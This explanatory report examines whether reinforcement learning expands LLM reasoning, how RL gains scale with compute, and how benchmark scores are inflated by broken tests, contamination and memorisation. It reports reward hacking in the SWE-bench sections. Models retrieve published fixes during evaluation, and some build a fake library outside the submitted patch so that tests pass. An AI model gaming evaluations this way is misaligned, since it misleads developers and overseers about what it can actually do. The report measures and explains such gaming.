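*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark.

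The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions were trained on GSM8K and MATH using GRPO, with a reward only for correct answers. On Minerva, one of six mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models, known for high scores on the AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but lost the lead as the number of attempts increased. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

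A model can improve on pass@1 while getting worse on pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises the success rate to 70% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@256 falls to 60%, but pass@1 rises to 42%, and a leaderboard would show only the rise.

The real models changed in a similar way. After training, their success rate was near 100% on more problems, 10% or 20% on fewer, and exactly zero on more. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. This is partly because trained models give less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's word choices as random as the base model's, it did slightly better over many attempts but still trailed the base model.

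Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved, but in less than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true of five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

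Small models can learn new kinds of reasoning from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The limit they found therefore seems to come from how reinforcement learning works, since a model that trains only on its own attempts has to find a good approach by chance before it can learn from it.

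### What counts as a new ability?

These experiments were small. One of the programming models trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *ProRL* (Liu and others, 2025), subtitled "Prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries in large language models", claims that it would. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), summarises the argument that, with enough training time on unfamiliar kinds of task, a model can find new solutions and learn to repeat them.

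The review reconciles the two positions by looking at how close a task is to what the base model can do. Reinforcement learning makes success more frequent on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its competence. We would expect this from GRPO, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The method samples many answers to find problems at or just beyond the limit of that range, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to reinforce the new approaches. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the new approaches came from the teacher, so the result agrees with what Yue and colleagues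 found about imitation and doesn't show that a model can make the same gains by practising alone.

In October 2026, researchers were still arguing about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) appeared that month with the subtitle "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach", and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) appeared with the subtitle "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

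Some of the disagreement is over what "new ability" means. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and a base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 7,500 attempts, so a set of 256 attempts will nearly always contain no success. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will finish the task 67% of the time. It has learned nothing new about any single step, but it can now do a task that it practically never finished before, which counts as a new ability by the standard of pass@256.

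Yue and colleagues mostly tested short problems with a single answer, where this effect is weaker. They suggest that training in which a model acts over many turns might overcome the limit. Their results are therefore good evidence about mathematics problems but weaker evidence about the long software and office tasks that developers now train on.

### What each view implies for saturation

If reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable, the highest score it can produce is roughly the share of tasks that the base model solves at least once in many attempts. That ceiling can be far above the model's current score. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms on 821 competition problems, and for each algorithm the trained model's pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Better training could in principle have added more than 40 points without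 teaching the models to solve any new problems.

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME is therefore compatible with either view. To decide between them, we would need to know how many of the problems its base model could solve given hundreds of attempts at each.

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already sometimes solve, no amount of it will help with tasks the base model never solves. A benchmark made of such tasks will remain unsaturated until something else, such as better pretraining, imitation of a stronger model, or a better harness, gives the model its first successes. If reinforcement learning can also add new abilities, it might eventually raise a score of zero, though the first gains could still take a long time.

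This suggests that one could predict how soon a new benchmark will saturate by running a base model hundreds of times on each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once. A benchmark with a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of 80% is likely to saturate much sooner than one where both are 5%. This test doesn't work for multiple-choice questions. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so GPQA Diamond would look easy to saturate for any model. Outsiders also rarely have access to the base versions of the leading commercial models.

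### How the gains grow with computing

Developers can partly predict how much a longer training run will help. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R after an amount of computing C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B} .$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C<sub>mid</sub> at 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1, it reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 46.7% after 4,000, 52% after 8,000 and 55.6% after 16,000. Each of these doublings in compute adds fewer percentage points than the one before.

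The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results from the next 50,000. Altogether, the experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, far beyond the budget of most university laboratories.

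The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise numbers in the calculations of the model's last layer. Small rounding differences between two parts of the training system had been distorting the updates. A plateau in one company's training run may therefore come from a fixable engineering problem. Other popular choices, such as the order in which the model sees problems, mainly changed how quickly it approached the ceiling.

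A better base model also helps. In the same study, a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs stop long before the curve flattens. Over the range that developers usually observe, a simpler law fits about as well:

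$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C / C_{\text{ref}}) .$$

Here C<sub>ref</sub> is a reference amount of computing, and the pass rate rises by the same number of points each time computing doubles. On average, both curves explained more than 99% of the variation in the data. Their predictions were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used for the fit, and less reliable in coding and planning. Even though the curves agree over the observed range, they can differ greatly beyond it, because one levels off and the other keeps rising. A good fit is therefore useful for planning the next doubling, but forecasters can't use it to predict the effect of a hundredfold increase.

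### More training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model's higher score may come from better reasoning at the same length or from longer reasoning. The difference affects cost because a developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the direct effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. He found that in the first reasoning models, training gave a noticeable boost even when the length of the reasoning stayed the same. Reasoning about 30 times longer gave a larger boost, though the models could make good use of that length only because of the training.

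Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about half as steeply with training, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with o3's score on a version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as three times as much thinking.

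The rule rests mainly on one company's results on one exam, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts. Ord also found a similar relationship between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, but he had to assume how much more training GPT-5 received.

A newer source of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can help separate the contribution of pretraining from that of later stages. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.) oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index:

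| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Longer thinking must account for some of the gain, but the two effects can't be separated using the table because OpenAI introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and longer thinking together, in o1.

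Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same difficulty. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. More reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and visible reasoning arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI doesn't try to separate their effects. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

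The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. If that is the reason, much of the gain on the other measures came from targeted training, since a reasoning model can presumably think at length on WeirdML too. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

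### Was the fast pace a one-off?

Even if reinforcement learning is inefficient, it added little to the total computing used for training at first because developers did so little of it. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The table shows how another tenfold increase would affect total training compute, depending on the starting point.

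| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training computing (pretraining = 1) | Effect of a further tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase costs almost nothing, but the last costs nearly ten times as much as everything before it. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. In October, Ord concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that gains might stop being cheap after one more tenfold increase.

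Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Earlier estimates equate that jump to about 1,000 times as much thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, it would have to increase a millionfold. This figure is very sensitive to the slope Ord read from the charts. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many factors of ten, the increase would be about 30,000-fold, which is still impractical for a company whose reinforcement learning already costs as much as its pretraining.

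The same reasoning led some forecasters to expect a slowdown. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model is predicted to complete half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months, but in 2024 and 2025 they doubled about every three and a half months. One forecast in early 2026 was that the seven-month pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing budgets.

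On this view, models would keep their gains, but growth would return to its old rate. Two years at the faster pace is nearly seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the slower one, so time horizons would end up about eleven times as long as on the old trend. Benchmarks released in 2027 or 2028 would last longer than those released in 2025, other things being equal, and anyone who extrapolated from recent benchmark lifetimes would predict saturation too early.

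The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. But the source of the progress may have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. A logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

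Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), concludes from the same figures that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the forecasters may have been right that the boost from reinforcement learning was temporary but wrong to expect a slowdown, because pretraining sped up in time to replace it.

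OpenAI measured the loss figures on a small amount of text from its own codebase, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. The figures also don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed in 2026, because loss doesn't reflect that stage of training.

Better pretraining could also renew the gains from reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other methods harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from much smaller models. If this is right, each better base model will occasionally solve some tasks that its predecessor never solved, and reinforcement learning can then make those successes reliable. Each new base model would then bring further gains for relatively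 little computing, without a millionfold increase.

Better methods are another way to get past Ord's limit, because Ord's estimate assumes that the return on computing stays about the same. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, less than ten times Ord's figure for pretraining models of o3's generation. This is evidence against the idea that progress must slow as soon as computing becomes expensive.

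It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can keep producing gains. Adopting reinforcement learning was an algorithmic advance that a company can make only once. Finding the next advance also takes experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

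## How much of a rise in score is real improvement?

A model's score on a benchmark can rise without the model getting better at the work the benchmark represents. The model may have memorized answers from its training data (contamination). It may get credit for wrong answers because the tasks are broken. It may find the published solution during the test and copy it. Its developer may also have trained it so narrowly on the test's format that the gain doesn't extend to other tasks. Errors in a benchmark can also lower scores, and corrections in 2026 showed that models were better at some tests than their scores had suggested. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that remove one of these effects and then measure the score again.

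### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The problems in the original SWE-bench came from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects and the fixes programmers wrote for them. Some descriptions were unclear and some tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and released 500 of them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on the new set had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to determine whether the slowdown came from limits in the models or flaws in the problems.

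OpenAI selected 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with. If the other 418 problems are sound, a programmer working only from the descriptions could expect to score at most about 84%. The top model was already within three points of that.

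In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected solutions that worked. One of these, from the code checker Pylint, involves adding support for Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 problems the tests were too wide, because they checked for things that weren't in the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests cover them all. The other seven had assorted faults.

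A problem whose tests require details missing from its description is nearly impossible to solve from the description alone, but much easier for a model that has memorized the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. Contamination may have added less than that, because some of the solutions may have been good guesses, or more, because memorization can also help with sound problems.

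OpenAI tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details that weren't in the prompt. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its line number from a problem's ID alone. This shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained from them.

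### Why 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro is an odd score

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of questioning had revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

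The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task with a tiny fault. The instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks have tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task still has to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Lax tests can explain part of this. The engineers named poor test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. By their count, a model that solved all the sound tasks (65.9%) and passed all the lax ones would score 75.3%. To reach 80.3%, it would still have to pass about a fifth of the remaining broken tasks, which had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. A model can do that by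 guessing what the tests require, remembering the original fix, or looking it up.

Strict and lax tests push scores in opposite directions. Let p be the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct solution, a the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and b the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The measured score is

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b .$$

Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones. A weak model that is right on 30% of tasks scores 31%, because the two errors almost cancel out. A strong model that is right on 90% scores only 73%. The score rises by 42 points, although the real improvement is 60.

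Broken tests therefore make progress look smaller than it is if the error rates stay the same, but those rates can change from one model to the next. If the strong model has memorised the function names and other details that the strict tests require, the tests stop rejecting its correct solutions (*a* = 0) and its score rises from 73% to 91%, although it writes no more correct solutions. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

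### Looking up the answer

Another weakness of benchmarks that use old bugs is that the fixes are already public. A model with internet access may find the corrected file online, and a careless test setup may include the fix in the repository's later history. Jain, who works at the AI coding tool company Cursor, measured the effect in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* by testing several models with and without access to these sources. The table gives results for three versions of Claude Opus at maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

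| Model | Usual setup | Lookup blocked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

In the usual setup, the score rose by about 15 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. With lookup blocked, it rose by 6 points, so about 60% of the apparent gain disappeared. The gap between the two setups was smaller for GPT models and didn't grow in the same way from one version to the next. Lookup therefore distorts comparisons between companies as well as over time.

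The effect was larger on SWE-Bench Pro. Blocking models from looking up answers lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 14 points and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, by about 21, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor says its own private benchmark avoids this problem, but it has little reason to exaggerate how much its own model cheats. The size of these drops depended on the prompt, and models looked up answers more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

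A high rate of copying is a bad guide to how far a model's score will fall when copying is blocked. An AI auditor that read the Opus 4.8 transcripts concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Those attempts account for about 55 points of its score, but blocking lookup lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved the problem without help in about three-quarters of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for another run. A leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them when the source was blocked.

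Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history when it runs the older benchmark, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Artificial Analysis instead replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents in mid-June. The Decoder reports that this lifted GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, past Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests, so one faulty benchmark had changed the ranking.

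### SWE-Bench Pro after repairs

Dan and colleagues, who include one of the benchmark's original designers, released a repaired version in October 2026. They used AI agents to look for faults in all 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents flagged. The new version drops 89 tasks and changes 391 others, for a total of 480 (66%). This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of the 480 the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running the whole repository's tests when it needed only a few.

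When a test checked for something that wasn't in the instructions, the team added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. One task is to write a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires "Sample", but models that followed the old instructions returned "Sample.app". Every configuration the researchers tried failed this task before the repair, and all five systems they checked afterwards solved it.

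The researchers also blocked lookup and graded each solution in a clean copy of the environment. Some models that couldn't download a software library had built a fake one outside their submitted patch, and the clean copy exposed this. Under these stricter conditions, Claude Opus 5 still solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, and the weakest of the eleven systems, Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%.

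These scores are higher than the 80.3% that led OpenAI to examine the original benchmark, even though cheating is harder. Newer models and fairer tasks both contributed, but the results don't show how much each did. The repairs may also favour the strongest models. Part of the search for faults began with tasks that Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 had failed, so it was more likely to find tests that wrongly rejected their solutions than tests that wrongly accepted them. The engineers discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) still classes 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks as wrong or hackable. The bug fixes were also public before any of these models existed, so the models may have memorised some of them. The 99.4% is good evidence that flawed tasks had been hiding ability, but it probably overstates how often Opus 5 would fix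 a new bug of the same difficulty.

### Errors in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath's errors mostly lowered scores. Its questions require an exact mathematical object, such as a large integer, so a wrong answer will almost never match the answer key by luck. But if the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. In the formula above, b is close to zero and a can be large.

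Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, at first thought that errors in the benchmark were rare. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. Models had collectively solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

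The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Models scored higher on the corrected version and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. The share of problems with errors is more than twice the share that had looked too hard for the models, so some of the apparent limits on the models' ability were probably mistakes in the test.

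The errors also affect how soon FrontierMath could have saturated. In Tier 4, the hardest section, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If a model could pass only the other 31, its highest possible score would have been 62%. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and by September a model had scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private ones. Some of the rise in scores since the first version came from the corrections, so a chart that joins old and new scores would exaggerate the speed of progress. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and exclusive access to some of its problems could still inflate scores.

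Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, compared the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. It estimated that about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. For example, the official answer to a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 is oganesson. Laboratories have only made a few atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. The exam's organisers commissioned their own review of a similar group of questions and arrived at about 18%.

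So many answers are wrong partly because of how designers chose the questions. They kept mainly questions that leading models had failed, and a model nearly always fails a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of candidate questions have a wrong key and models correctly answer 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, the models will fail all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so faulty questions make up 21% of the exam, up from 5% of the candidates. Filtering with better models raises this share further. A low score on a newly filtered benchmark therefore partly reflects the benchmark's own errors, and the top score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

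### Telling memory from skill

A benchmark can reward memorisation even when its answer key has no errors. The simplest way to check is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. The drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce text from GSM8K. Memorisation had therefore inflated some GSM8K scores by 2024, but it couldn't explain why the best models did so well.

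New questions are much more expensive to write for software than for school arithmetic. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, instead disguised the familiar code in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the problem descriptions, rearranged the files, rewrote some of the code without changing what it does, and changed the project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They kept the bugs and the tests the same.

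| Model | Original | Disguised | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

Gemini's drop is not comparable with the other models' because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the clearest signs of contamination. Changing the names caused most of the fall in scores, while rewording the descriptions made almost no difference. Models also had to search more. On one Django problem, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

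Disguised code might be harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that were newer than the model. It scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, and they conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in itself. But 17.27% is only 19 problems. If the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer problems, which is close to what chance could produce or hide. Knowing a popular library well is also different from remembering the answers to a test. A programmer who has used Django for years would be slower if someone renamed everything in it, and nobody would call that experience contamination. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore reflects the loss of some useful knowledge as well as memorised answers.

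Reinforcement learning can raise a score without teaching the model anything about the subject. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by about 29 points, but rewarding only wrong answers raised it by about 24, and random rewards by about 21. Rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the expected format raised it by about 15. Most of these gains didn't appear in Llama or OLMo models.

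Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a model that improves when trained on them must already have been able to solve the additional problems. Qwen2.5-Math often worked through a problem by writing Python code, without running it, and was more accurate when it did. Training increased the share of answers that used code from about 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were random. "Spurious Rewards" attributes this increase to the clipping in GRPO, which can favour answers the model was already likely to give. The gain is real in that the model gives more correct answers, but a higher score on MATH-500 doesn't show that the rewards taught it to reason.

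Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered memorization as another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Qwen's rate was zero on problems published after Qwen2.5's release. On a new test of randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which the model couldn't have seen before, correct rewards brought steady improvement, but random and wrong ones did not.

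The two explanations are compatible, since a model may have memorised many problems and also acquired a useful habit that training can strengthen. Either way, gains by Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Memorisation may also have affected the comparison by Yue and colleagues, who found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when given hundreds of attempts. Several of their base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, and some of those models' rare successes could have come from memorisation. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with a Llama model and on programming problems, so contamination of Qwen2.5 can't fully explain it.

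### Problems without an answer key

Open problems in mathematics provide the best evidence that some of the progress is real. When nobody knows the solution, a model can't have memorised it, looked it up or matched a faulty answer key. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof step by step.

In the summer of 2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics was still the gold-medal performance by OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in the few months before December 2026, AI systems or people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to help prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

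A list of famous successes leaves out the failures, but one large release allows a rough estimate of the success rate. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The results include apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. OpenAI included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Within days it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

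Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model had not just solved problems that a computer could settle by searching through many candidates for a lucky counterexample.

The results didn't require enormous amounts of computing. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. The 9% success rate is evidence of considerable ability, though it would look poor on a benchmark, because mathematicians had not managed to solve these problems.

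Some researchers now use open problems as benchmarks. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in 35 areas of theoretical computer science that were all open on 1 January 2026. For each problem, they estimate the probability that someone has since published a solution, and record the earliest date they can find. A fixed list like this includes the problems that remain unsolved as well as those that have been solved. Unlike MATH-500, it can't be scored automatically, because a person or a proof checker has to examine each new solution.

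Real progress on open problems makes it much more plausible that high scores on FrontierMath reflect mathematical ability. It is weaker evidence about scores in software engineering, because mathematics has unusually good verifiers, and a model trained to find proofs may improve quickly at mathematics without improving as much at work whose results are harder to check. For SWE-bench Multilingual, the best available estimate of real improvement still comes from Jain's experiment, in which about 40% of the gain between two versions of Claude Opus remained after the answers became unavailable.

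## Which tasks resist saturation, and do high scores carry over to real work?

Models improve most slowly at tasks where it takes a lot of effort to tell good work from bad. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, and that much of what people do at work is different. Models still trail experts at judging research ideas. They also perform well below what leaderboards would suggest when organisations try them on their employees' tasks.

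### What the slow-moving tasks have in common

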